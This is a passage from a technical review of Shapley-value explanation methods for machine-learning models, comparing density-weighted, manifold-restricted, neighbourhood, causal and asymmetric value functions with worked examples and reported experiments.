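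Assuming P and NP differ, the results show that for the models in the first row of the table, marginal values can be computed in polynomial time but conditional values cannot, even with the same tree and the same correlated data.

The gap disappears for models whose output is hard to analyse. To show this for majority votes, Marzouk and colleagues start from a logical formula that requires all of its $m$ clauses to hold. They build one tree per clause, which votes yes if its clause holds and an extra feature is switched on, and add $m-1$ trees that always vote no. The ensemble therefore outputs yes only if every clause holds. With a baseline of all zeros and an explained input of all ones, the extra feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard to decide. Computing each $v(S)$ takes only one run of the ensemble, so the difficulty again lies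 in the sum.

Averaging the trees' outputs instead of counting votes removes this obstacle. Anyone who needs exact marginal values from a tree ensemble should therefore explain its averaged or summed score, not the class chosen by majority vote.

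## Restricting model evaluations to realistic data

Several methods keep the marginal rule's intervention on the inputs but discount or discard the model's output when the spliced input is unrealistic. Their developers want explanations that don't depend on how a model behaves off the manifold, without estimating a conditional distribution for every coalition. The need is greatest when features are redundant. For a simple class of models, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that marginal values reveal nothing about a model's outputs on real data if all the data lie on a diagonal.

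### Multiplying the output by the density of the data

Yeh and colleagues proposed the Joint Baseline value function in 2022. It takes the absent features from a fixed reference input $x'$, as the baseline rule does, and multiplies the model's output by the density $p$ of the data at the spliced input:

$$v_{\text{JB}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

When a splice is unrealistic, $p$ is close to zero, so the model's output gets little weight. A variant averages the product $f\cdot p$ over random baselines. Both versions use the ordinary Shapley calculation with $f\cdot p$ in place of $f$.

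In the earlier example, two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model is $f=x_1$. With the baseline $(0,0)$ and the explained input $(1,1)$, the splices $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have probability zero, so both single-feature coalitions have value 0. The full coalition's value is the model output times the input's probability, $1\times0.5=0.5$, so each feature gets 0.25. The baseline rule would give 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Here the second feature gets half of the credit, even though the model doesn't use it, because it affects how realistic the input is.

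Yeh and colleagues justify the product with axioms about the value function itself:

- Linearity: $v$ is linear in $f$ and in $p$.
- Symmetry: if $f$, $p$, the explained input and the baseline all treat two features alike, adding either one to a coalition has the same effect.
- Dummy player: if neither $f$ nor $p$ depends on a feature, adding that feature to a coalition changes nothing.
- Null player: $v(\emptyset)$ depends only on $f(x')$ and $p(x')$.
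- Efficiency: $v(N)-v(\emptyset)=f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$.
- Set relevance: $v(S)$ depends only on $f$ and $p$ at inputs that match the explained input on the features in $S$.
- Robustness: changes to the model in regions of low density have little effect on $v$, in a sense made exact below.

They prove that the Joint Baseline value function is the only one that satisfies all seven axioms. By set relevance, one can replace $f$ and $p$ with versions whose features in $S$ are fixed at $x_S$. These versions don't depend on the features in $S$, so $v(S)$ equals $v(\emptyset)$ by the dummy player axiom. The null player axiom then implies that $v(S)$ depends only on $f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$ and $p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$. Linearity makes $v(S)$ a multiple of their product, and efficiency sets the multiple to 1. The proof doesn't need symmetry or robustness.

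The theorem is less persuasive than it sounds, because the efficiency axiom already requires the attributions to sum to a difference in $f\cdot p$. Someone who wants to know why the prediction is $f(x)$ has no reason to accept that requirement. Suppose a model returns 1 for every input, and its two features are independent with standard normal distributions. If the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the explained input is $(2,0)$, the first feature gets an attribution of −0.14 because 2 is a rarer value than 0. For the same reason, adding a constant to any model's output changes its Joint Baseline attributions.

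A more extreme case comes from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, in which Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose an alternative. The two features are again independent and standard normal, and the model is $f=\exp(x_1^2/2)$, which uses only the first. The product is

$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2},$$

which depends only on the second. At the input $(1,1)$ with random baselines, a coalition's value is about 0.097 if $x_2$ is known and 0.113 if it isn't, whatever we know about $x_1$. The used feature therefore gets exactly zero and the unused one gets −0.016. (The model's average output is infinite, so its marginal values exist only for a finite sample, but the density-weighted calculation involves only finite numbers.)

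The practical attraction of the Joint Baseline method is that it needs only the joint density at each splice. Yeh and colleagues estimate this density by training a classifier to distinguish real data from noise, where the noise consists of splices that are all equally likely. If the classifier sees equal amounts of both and its output $c(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is real, then

$$c(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(x)=q\,\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)},$$

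where $q$ is the constant density of the noise. An output of 0.9, for example, means a density of $9q$. The value of $q$ is unimportant because it multiplies every attribution equally. With uniformly distributed baselines, the Joint Baseline value is the conditional value times $p(x_S)$, up to a constant. The method saves the effort of computing $p(x_S)$, which requires summing over all values of the absent features.

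### Discarding splices outside a region

Taufiq and colleagues call their alternative ManifoldShap. It leaves the model's outputs unchanged but ignores every splice outside a chosen region $Z$. If the absent features come from the data as in the marginal rule, the value function is

$$v_Z(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbb{1}_Z(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{1}_Z(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]},$$

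where $\mathbb{1}_Z$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. If 30 of 100 splices fall inside $Z$, the coalition's value is the model's average output on those 30. The attributions add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average prediction for data inside $Z$.

Both expectations in the ratio are marginal, so one can estimate the numerator and the denominator from the same splices. The only extra component is a classifier that labels each splice as inside or outside $Z$. One can also compute the value by redrawing the absent features until the splice falls inside $Z$. Taufiq and colleagues say that the calculation requires no more computation than the marginal one. That is true of the number of model runs, but if only 1% of splices are inside $Z$, a thousand runs yield about ten useful outputs.

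The region of realistic inputs, $Z$, can be defined by density or by probability mass. The density version keeps all inputs where $p(x)>\varepsilon$. Densities vary widely between datasets, so it is hard to choose a sensible $\varepsilon$ in advance. The mass version fixes the share $\alpha$ of the data that the region must contain and uses the highest density threshold that achieves it. For one standard normal feature and $\alpha=0.95$, this gives the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, with a threshold of about 0.058. If the threshold is above zero, no smaller region contains as much of the data. But density depends on the scale used for each feature. Replacing income with its logarithm changes which inputs have the highest density, and so changes $Z$.

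The analyst has to estimate the region. Taufiq and colleagues use an autoencoder, a density estimate that averages over nearby points, or a classifier trained to recognise data points with some features altered. The density estimate works well for a few features but needs far more data as the number of features grows. With 20 features, halving its mean squared error takes about 64 times as many data points.

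The region $Z$ also needs some width. If two continuous features were always equal, a splice would land exactly on the line $x_1=x_2$ with probability zero, and the denominator of the ratio would be zero. So $Z$ has to be a band around the line, and someone has to choose its width.

### The size of the region and credit for unused features

ManifoldShap can still give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, which is the conditional rule's best-known drawback. This happens in the earlier example with two features that are always equal, the model $f=x_1$ and the input $(1,1)$, if $Z$ contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. When we know only that $x_2=1$, half of the splices are $(0,1)$, which is outside $Z$. The rest are $(1,1)$, so the coalition's value is 1. All four coalitions then have the same values as under the conditional rule, and the unused feature $x_2$ again gets 0.25.

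No method, however it discards splices, can both ignore off-manifold behaviour completely and always give unused features zero attribution. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same outputs on all real data, so any method that ignores their behaviour elsewhere must give them the same attributions. But if unused features always got zero, the second feature would get zero for the model $x_1$ and all of the attribution for the model $x_2$.

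Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero attribution if $Z$ is a box, which sets a separate range for each feature, and the unused feature always lies within its range. A box can exclude extreme values but not contradictory combinations of individually common values, such as "never married" and "husband". The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of splice that motivated the method.

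Now suppose the two features are usually equal, with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each making up 45% of the data and the mixed pairs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ each making up 5%. The attributions at $(1,1)$ depend on whether $Z$ includes the mixed pairs.

| | Feature 1 (used) | Feature 2 (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, all four pairs in $Z$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, only the equal pairs in $Z$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
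| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With the larger region, ManifoldShap gives the same attributions as the marginal rule, so the model's behavior on the mixed pairs can still affect them. With the smaller region, that behavior has no effect, but the unused feature gets even more credit than under the conditional rule. This is because ManifoldShap treats the mixed pairs as impossible, while the conditional rule weights them by how often they occur.

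Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy, meaning closeness to the marginal values. They tested it with the model $f=x_1$ and a second feature that was a sine function of the first plus a little noise. When $Z$ covered the whole plane, ManifoldShap gave the same values as the marginal rule. As $Z$ shrank to contain 90% and then 85% of the data, the unused feature's Shapley values spread out but remained closer to zero than the conditional values. At 80% they were no longer centred on zero. In another test with two normally distributed features, ManifoldShap was far less sensitive than the conditional rule to moderate correlation, but the two behaved similarly at a correlation of 0.99.

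They also prove that, among methods that average the model's output over some distribution inside $Z$, none is closer to the marginal rule than ManifoldShap. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Many other distributions are equally close, so the result doesn't single out ManifoldShap's way of redistributing the discarded probability. For example, moving all of it onto the explained input would do equally well by this measure but give quite different attributions.

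### Comparing an input with its neighbours

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed a method that needs no estimate of the manifold. Neighbourhood SHAP gives a background data point $x^{(i)}$ more weight if it resembles the explained input on the absent features:

$$v_{\text{nbrd}}(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(x_S,x^{(i)}_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|x^{(i)}_{\bar S}-x_{\bar S}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

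The formula resembles the empirical estimator of Aas and colleagues, but that estimator compares points on the known features because it is meant to approximate the conditional distribution. In this formula, the replacement values are close to the values they replace, so the splice stays near the explained input. If the manifold is reasonably smooth and the bandwidth $\sigma$ is small, the splice also stays near the manifold.

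A very large bandwidth gives the marginal rule. As the bandwidth approaches zero, every splice approaches the explained input and all the attributions vanish. In between, the attributions divide the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for similar inputs, rather than the overall average. On one hot day in a dataset of bicycle rentals, temperature had a positive marginal value but a negative neighbourhood value. Both were reasonable, since rentals rose with temperature overall (correlation 0.47) but fell slightly with temperature among similarly hot days (−0.08). The same model runs can be reused for every bandwidth, so Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths instead of choosing one.

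They expected small neighbourhoods to keep the properties of marginal values, including zero credit for unused features. This holds when the features are independent, but not always when they are correlated. In the example with two equal features, let each mismatched feature halve a point's weight. At $(1,1)$, when both features are absent, the average prediction among neighbours is 0.8, because the point $(0,0)$ has a weight of one quarter. When only the unused feature is known, the comparison covers one feature instead of two, so the weight of $(0,0)$ rises to one half and the average falls to 0.67. The unused feature gets half of this drop, −0.07. The second average also includes the splice $(0,1)$, which never occurs in the data.

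Later methods adopt local comparison without restricting the model to realistic inputs. *VARSHAP* (2025) perturbs each feature independently around the explained input and proposes conditional distributions as a future extension. *Local Spatial TreeSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions of flood resilience, gives nearby places more weight in the counts that Tree SHAP uses at each split. This compares a place with its surroundings but does not change how Tree SHAP handles absent features.

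### Two definitions of robustness

Yeh and colleagues call a value function strongly $T$-robust if, for any two models $f_1$ and $f_2$,

$$\max_x|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad|v_{f_1}(S)-v_{f_2}(S)|\le T\delta\ \text{ for every }S.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, the second model may differ from the first by 1 where the density is 0.01, and by 1,000 where it is 0.00001. The Joint Baseline value function meets this definition with $T=1$, because each $v(S)$ is the product $f\cdot p$ at a single input. The baseline, marginal and conditional rules don't meet it for any finite $T$.

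The conditional rule can fail even if Frye and colleagues are right that conditional values ignore a model's behaviour off the manifold, as a version of the example in Yeh and colleagues' proof shows. Suppose the model is $x_1$, the two features are independent standard normals, and the input to explain is $(0,5)$. Suppose we then add 1,000 to the output whenever $x_2$ is between 4.99 and 5.01. The data density there is so low that the change in output, weighted by that density, is at most about 0.0006. But the expected output given $x_2=5$ rises from 0 to 1,000, because the conditional rule considers only inputs with $x_2=5$ and gives them full weight however rare they are.

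Frye and colleagues are right that models have the same conditional values if they agree wherever data can occur. Yeh and colleagues change the model at inputs that are very rare but possible. The two groups disagree about whether "off-manifold" means zero density or low density.

In this example, the prediction being explained also changes from 0 to 1,000, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. Any value function with $v(N)=f(x)$ fails the definition if it applies to arbitrarily rare inputs. The Joint Baseline function meets the definition because it explains $f\cdot p$ instead of $f$, and ManifoldShap does because it explains only inputs inside $Z$. When $Z$ is the region where $p(x)>\varepsilon$, ManifoldShap is strongly $T$-robust with $T=1/\varepsilon$, a loose bound if $\varepsilon$ is small. The conditional rule could still fail if it were restricted to common inputs,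 because the definition allows ever larger changes in $f$ as the absent features move into the tails of their distribution.

Taufiq and colleagues prefer a definition based on a region $Z'$. If the two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z'$, the value function must change by at most $T\delta$, however much the models differ outside $Z'$. ManifoldShap meets this definition with $T=1$ whenever $Z'$ contains $Z$, since it never uses an output from outside $Z$. The other methods fail unless $Z'$ contains all of the data. The empty coalition, whose value is the average prediction, shows this for the marginal and conditional rules. If $Z'$ contains 99.9% of the data and a change adds 1,000 only to the outputs outside it, the average prediction rises by 1.

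| Value function | Changes of up to $\delta/p(x)$ | Changes of up to $\delta$ inside $Z'$, unlimited outside |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, marginal, conditional | Not robust | Not robust |
| Joint Baseline | $T=1$ | Not robust |
| ManifoldShap, $p(x)>\varepsilon$ | $T=1/\varepsilon$ | $T=1$ if $Z'$ contains $Z$ |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | Not robust | Not robust |

The entries for Neighbourhood SHAP follow from the same arguments, because the method assigns the full coalition the value $f(x)$ and gives every data point some weight.

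Robustness in the second sense isn't always desirable. A lender's model that returned absurd scores for one real applicant in a thousand would have a serious fault, and ManifoldShap could hide it by design. This definition of robustness suits an auditor who worries about deception on inputs that no applicant could submit, provided that $Z$ contains every input that an applicant could submit.

### Tests on altered models

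Yeh and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, with a deliberate bias by sex. They then altered it to reverse its response to sex on unrealistic inputs, while keeping its predictions the same for at least 98% of the test data. In the original model, sex received a clearly positive share of the attribution under every rule. After the alteration, its baseline and marginal shares became negative, its estimated conditional shares fell by more than half, and its Joint Baseline shares fell only slightly.

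The conditional results don't test the exact conditional rule. For one estimate, Yeh and colleagues altered the surrogate model itself. For the other, they weighted random splices by the classifier's density, with the classifier's output restricted to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even the least realistic splices therefore kept some weight, so the altered outputs could affect the estimate.

They also explained a network that classifies images from 50 ImageNet categories. To test the attributions, they removed pixels from 50 images in order of Shapley value and measured the area under the curve as the score fell. A smaller area means the removed pixels mattered more. They also measured the correlation between the attributions of random groups of pixels and the effect of removing them, where higher is better.

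| | Joint Baseline | Baseline | Conditional (surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, output times density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Area, output alone | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| Correlation for random groups | 0.182 | 0.132 | 0.119 |

The Joint Baseline method was best at finding pixels that affect $f\cdot p$, which is what it explains, and the baseline method was best for the model's output alone. Training the density classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 for the surrogate. But computing the attributions took half an hour per image with any method, even with only ten random orders of the pixels. The Joint Baseline calculation counted a pixel's contribution only when the pixel was among the last fifth added, on the grounds that earlier coalitions have almost no density. With ten orders, about one pixel in nine would, by chance, never be in the last fifth and so get no credit.

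Taufiq and colleagues first used two normal features with a correlation of 0.85 and the true function $x_1$. They counted how often the unused feature got the larger absolute attribution at 500 points. This never happened with unrestricted interventional values, which equal the marginal values for this function. It happened at 4% of points with ManifoldShap, about 20% with the density-weighted method using random baselines, and more than 30% with exact conditional values. They then changed the function outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. The share of such points rose to over 50% for the unrestricted values but only to about 10% for ManifoldShap, the lowest of the four methods.

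They treat the marginal values of the true function as correct, so they count the conditional rule's 30% as error. But the two-feature formula in the first section predicts a 32% share for this correlation, so the rule was working as intended. Minorics and Blöbaum also co-wrote the 2019 paper that argued for the marginal rule. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that ManifoldShap recovers the unaltered function's marginal values better than competing methods after someone has tampered with the function.

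The advantage persisted with more features. With 100, 200 and 500 features, every pair correlated at 0.9, ManifoldShap ranked the one used feature first for over 80% of points in an altered model. The marginal rule ranked another feature first for over 90%. With 50 features, Taufiq and colleagues varied how long they trained the density estimate:

| Used feature ranked first | 10 rounds of training | 50 rounds | 200 rounds | Exact density |
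|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManifoldShap | 79.9% | 78.5% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Density-weighted, random baselines | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

ManifoldShap tolerates a poor density estimate because it only uses the estimate to check whether the density is above a threshold. The density-weighted method did badly even with the exact density, so the problem here was using the product $f\cdot p$, not errors in estimating $p$.

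The tests of ManifoldShap on real data used COMPAS, which has records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and Communities and Crime, which describes communities in the United States. Each model used only race, or a community's racial make-up, on realistic inputs. On unrealistic inputs it used added columns that were correlated with race. The marginal, conditional and density-weighted methods all ranked an added column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 points and never ranked an added column first. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues had earlier run a COMPAS test on ten people. In that test, an unrelated column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, which gave race a larger share of the attribution than Kernel SHAP did.

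These tests favour the restricted methods in one respect. Yeh and colleagues and Taufiq and colleagues each used the same estimate of the realistic region to decide both where to alter the model and which outputs to discount. In practice, an auditor and someone hiding a bias wouldn't know each other's estimates, and altered outputs could enter the explanation wherever the two estimates differed.

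In the COMPAS test, an added column could equal 1 only for defendants recorded as African American. A perfectly accurate region would exclude every splice that combined a 1 with another race, and the column would then get credit, as the unused feature did in the example with two equal features. ManifoldShap gave the added columns zero credit, which suggests that its estimated region admitted such splices. A more accurate region could have made the attributions look worse by Taufiq and colleagues' standard.

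### Hard rules and estimated regions

In 2026, Lee and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on their artificial loan model, which responds to life stage only when it contradicts age. ManifoldShap's estimated region allowed the contradiction in 5.1% of coalitions, far less often than Kernel SHAP did, but ManifoldShap still ranked life stage above age for a substantial share of applicants. Lee and colleagues' own method, RelShap, exactly enforces the rule that life stage must match age, and it always ranked age first. RelShap can also be combined with other ways of drawing absent features, so an analyst could enforce known rules exactly and use an estimated region for the rest.

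*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), which studies a different kind of local explanation, also distinguishes rare inputs from inadmissible ones. Perturbing census data in a way that preserved the features' correlations produced fewer low-density inputs, but still often gave negative values to quantities that can't be negative. A density threshold may not remove these values either, because a smooth density estimate can remain high just below zero when many real values lie close to zero.

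*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) objects to any input that mixes values from two data points, arguing that most users want to understand a model on the data it was built for. ManifoldShap does not meet this standard, because the splices it evaluates inside $Z$ still mix values from two data points. Sarpong and Commey accept realistic perturbations as the principled remedy, but point out that they require an additional model whose validity someone must check. An analyst using ManifoldShap can start this check by reporting the share of splices that fall inside $Z$ for each coalition size, and how the attributions change as $\alpha$ moves from, say, 0.99 to 0.9.

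## Using causal and functional relations between features

Analysts often know how some features are related, such as that education affects income or that one column is the ratio of two others. Several methods use this knowledge in the Shapley calculation, either to choose the values they give absent features or to choose the orders in which they add features.

### Two meanings of "interventional"

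Janzing and colleagues used $do(X_S=x_S)$ to mean setting the model's inputs, which gives the marginal rule. The notation can also describe a change in the world. If someone gets more education, for example, their income may also rise, so both inputs change for a model that uses both.

Heskes and colleagues have this kind of change in mind. Their value function is

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr],$$

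where the absent features have the distribution they would have if someone had set the known features in the real world. They call the results causal Shapley values because "interventional" already stood for the marginal kind. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes them as contributions to the true outcome, but the formula averages $f$, the model's prediction. They explain how real changes would alter the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

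If the causal diagram has no loops and no hidden common causes, the calculation is simple. One draws the absent features in causal order, each from its distribution given its direct causes:

$$P\bigl(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr)=\prod_{j\in\bar S}P\bigl(X_j\mid \text{direct causes of }X_j\bigr).$$

Direct causes in $S$ take their values from the explained input. A known feature therefore influences the simulated values of its effects but not of its causes, whereas under the conditional rule it influences both.

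### A two-feature chain in numbers

Suppose a lender's score is $f=x_1+2x_2$, where $x_1$ is education and $x_2$ is income. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5 because education raises income. An applicant at $(1,1)$ has a score of 3, and the average score is 0.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
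| $v(\{\text{education}\})$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $v(\{\text{income}\})$ | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| $v(\{\text{education, income}\})$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of education | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value of income | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

Setting education to 1 raises the expected income to 0.5, so the expected score is $1+2\times0.5=2$. Setting income to 1 does not change education, so the expected score is again 2. But observing an income of 1 raises the expected education above average, so the conditional column has 2.5. In the transfer formula for two features, $\frac r2(b_2x_1-b_1x_2)$, the causal rule keeps the first term and drops the second.

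Heskes and colleagues also split each causal value into a direct and an indirect effect. Let $P$ be the features ahead of feature $i$ in some order and $R$ the features behind it. Then

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_P,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_P)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(x_P)\bigr],$$

$$\text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(x_P,x_i)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_P,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_P)\bigr].$$

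The direct effect is the change in the model's output when $x_i$ is set while the features in $R$ keep their old distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts as a result of setting $x_i$. When education joins first, it has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 1 through income. When it joins last, it has only the direct effect, so its direct effect averages 1 and its indirect effect averages 0.5. Income has no indirect effect here, and marginal Shapley values never include indirect effects.

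The same data would fit other causal stories, and the causal values depend on which one the analyst believes:

| Assumed source of the correlation | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Education affects income | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Income affects education | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| A hidden common cause affects both | 1 | 2 |
| Each affects the other | 1.25 | 1.75 |

If two features are dependent only because they share a hidden common cause, their causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones, because changing either feature doesn't change the other. The causal values equal the conditional ones if the features influence each other.

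Causal Shapley values do not keep the model's inputs on the data manifold. To find $v(\{\text{income}\})$, the calculation pairs this applicant's income with education values drawn from the whole population. This is harmless at a correlation of 0.5, but if the two features were nearly equal, it would produce the same unrealistic combinations as the marginal rule.

The 13-degree days mentioned earlier come from an example in which a boosted-tree model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December. Heskes and colleagues assumed that the time of year affects the weather. Under this assumption, causal Shapley values attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and the attributions differed between the two days. They find this more natural, citing psychological research on how people compare events with what is normal,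 but they did not test it on users. Nobody knows the correct attributions for those days.

### Averaging over fewer orders

A year earlier, Frye, Rowat and Feige had proposed a different use of causal knowledge in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They keep the conditional value function but give the orders of joining unequal weights $w(R)$, which sum to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_R w(R)\,\bigl[v(S_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(S_i^R)\bigr].$$

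To favour root causes, we can give equal weight to every feature order in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the other orders. In the lending example, only the order with education first receives weight, so education gets 2, its whole effect on the score, and income gets the remaining 1.

This gives up the symmetry axiom, so two features that add the same amount to every coalition can have different values. Efficiency, linearity and the dummy player axiom still hold because they hold in each order separately. Frye, Rowat and Feige argue that symmetry is undesirable when one feature completely determines another, since an analyst may then want to credit only the cause. The drawback is that a feature the model ignores can receive all the credit. For example, this happens to feature 2 if the model is $f=x_1$, the two features are always equal, and feature 2 causes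 feature 1.

Adding causes before their effects also gives the Shapley values a causal meaning without requiring unrealistic inputs, if the causal order is complete and there are no hidden common causes. Under these conditions, the conditional and causal value functions agree on every coalition that occurs in the permitted orders.

Under the marginal rule, restricting the orders changes nothing for a linear model, because education adds 1 and income adds 2 in either order. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the marginal rule breaking the relationship between the features. That explanation is incomplete, because the order can matter even for independent features if the model contains interactions. Gender and credit record were independent in the first section's loan model, yet requiring gender to come first would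 change its value from −27.6 to −19.1 and the credit record's from 17.4 to 9.

Heskes and colleagues object to asymmetric Shapley values with an example. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If an analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength from feature 1 to feature 2, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, while the causal values stay at 1/4. A very weak arrow produces nearly the same change in the asymmetric values.

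*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that a cause that always joins first can never get credit for working together with its effects. It also objects to causal Shapley values because they include orders where an effect joins before its cause. The paper argues that it makes no sense to force income to its observed value without the education that helped produce it. A defender could answer that interventions override the usual causes by definition, and that people do inherit money. The paper's method divides credit among the arrows of the causal diagram instead of the features. Education's direct arrow to the output can then join after income's arrow to the output, while education's arrow to income remains a separate player.

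### What the asymmetric values found

Frye, Rowat and Feige explained a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country ahead of the other eight features. Sex had a small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

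For questions of fairness, they reversed the order. They simulated college admissions in which women applied more often to the competitive department, and put department before gender, so that gender's value measures what it adds once the department is known. That value was zero when admissions were fair and positive when unrecorded referrals favoured men. Marginal values should do well on this test too, since a perfect model of the fair data would not use gender. But if the college had recorded the referrals, a model could use them in place of gender, which would bring gender's marginal value to zero but not its asymmetric value.

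Their strongest evidence comes from one-second recordings of brain activity, which a network classified as showing a seizure or not. When the 178 time steps are kept in order, each step's global value should be the accuracy gained by adding that step to the earlier ones. They checked this by training separate networks on only the first $t$ steps, and the running totals of the global values closely matched those networks' accuracy.

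### Genes and the relapse of colorectal cancer

Van de Wiel and colleagues used asymmetric values to study why adding genetic data to a medical model that already includes disease stage often improves its predictions very little. They used records of 845 colorectal cancer patients, 253 of whom had a recorded event such as a relapse. Their best model, a random forest, used the activity of 500 genes, genetic summaries, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site.

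They measured performance with the C-index, roughly the chance of correctly ordering two patients by how soon they relapse, where 0.5 is a coin toss. The full model scored 0.754, and a model retrained without any genetic data scored 0.731. By that measure the genes contribute only 0.023. Global Shapley values instead divide the whole 0.254 above a coin toss:

| | All orders | Genes before stage |
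|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The genes get half of the total when all feature orders are included, because the conditional rule shares credit between correlated features. Requiring genes to precede stage raises their share to about two thirds. The model and the patients are the same in both columns, so the increase comes entirely from the assumption that genes affect stage and not the reverse. This assumption is plausible for inherited mutations, but gene activity in a tumour can also change as the disease advances.

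Van de Wiel and colleagues call the small drop in performance, 0.023, misleading. It does mislead anyone who wants to know whether genes matter to the disease, but a hospital that already knows the disease stage needs this figure to decide whether to pay for a gene test.

They warn against reading their values causally without further assumptions. They explain that they did not use causal Shapley values because they would have had to specify whether the correlations with age, gender and tumour site come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence, which is seldom clear from clinical data.

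### Features that are exact functions of others

Some features are defined by others. A bank's table might contain income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. If an applicant earns 50,000 and owes 10,000, her ratio is 0.2. Replacing only her ratio with another applicant's could give her a ratio of 0.8, which is impossible with her income and debt. Causal Shapley values don't help when only the ratio is known, because they require setting the ratio by intervention, and nobody can do that without changing the income or the debt.

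RelShap, the method of Lee and colleagues, enforces functional dependencies between features. A dependency $A\to B$ means that the value of $A$ determines the value of $B$. Whenever a coalition contains $A$, RelShap gives $B$ the value determined by $A$ and fills in the remaining features from the data. It gets these rules from the database's declared structure, the query that produced the table and a search of the data. RelShap can also enforce permitted ranges and forbidden combinations.

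In the paper's worked example, a model refuses a loan to a self-employed applicant aged 35. Kernel SHAP ranks life stage first, with a value of 0.23, but some of the inputs it constructs pair that age with the life stage "older". RelShap sets life stage to "middle" whenever the age is known, and life stage then gets a value of zero and age ranks first. Both calculations covered every coalition, so the difference isn't due to sampling error. Lee and colleagues note that a feature determined by others won't always get zero.

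Suppose $x_1$ is a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, $x_2$ is half of $x_1$ rounded up, and $f=x_1+x_2$. At $(8,4)$, the marginal Shapley values are 3.5 and 1.5. Lee and colleagues' formulas for RelShap give 4.25 and 0.75, so half of $x_2$'s credit moves to $x_1$, the feature that determines it. The causal Shapley values are the same as RelShap's if $x_1$ causes $x_2$.

However, the formulas conflict with the paper's own definition of the method. They allow $x_1$ to be anything from 1 to 8 when only $x_2=4$ is known, which includes the impossible input $(1,4)$. The definition allows only inputs that satisfy the rules, so $x_1$ would have to be 7 or 8. The values would then be 2.75 and 2.25, the same as under the conditional rule, and credit would move towards $x_2$ instead of away from it.

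An optional mode traces each row back to the original database. In the loan example only one applicant is 35, so in this mode knowing the age also fixes employment and total transactions. But the next 35-year-old to apply may not be self-employed. This mode is a form of exact matching, which is unreliable when values are unique in the sample. On a standard business database, it replaced almost all of the three top-ranked features under two of the three algorithms tested, perhaps partly because of matches on unique values.

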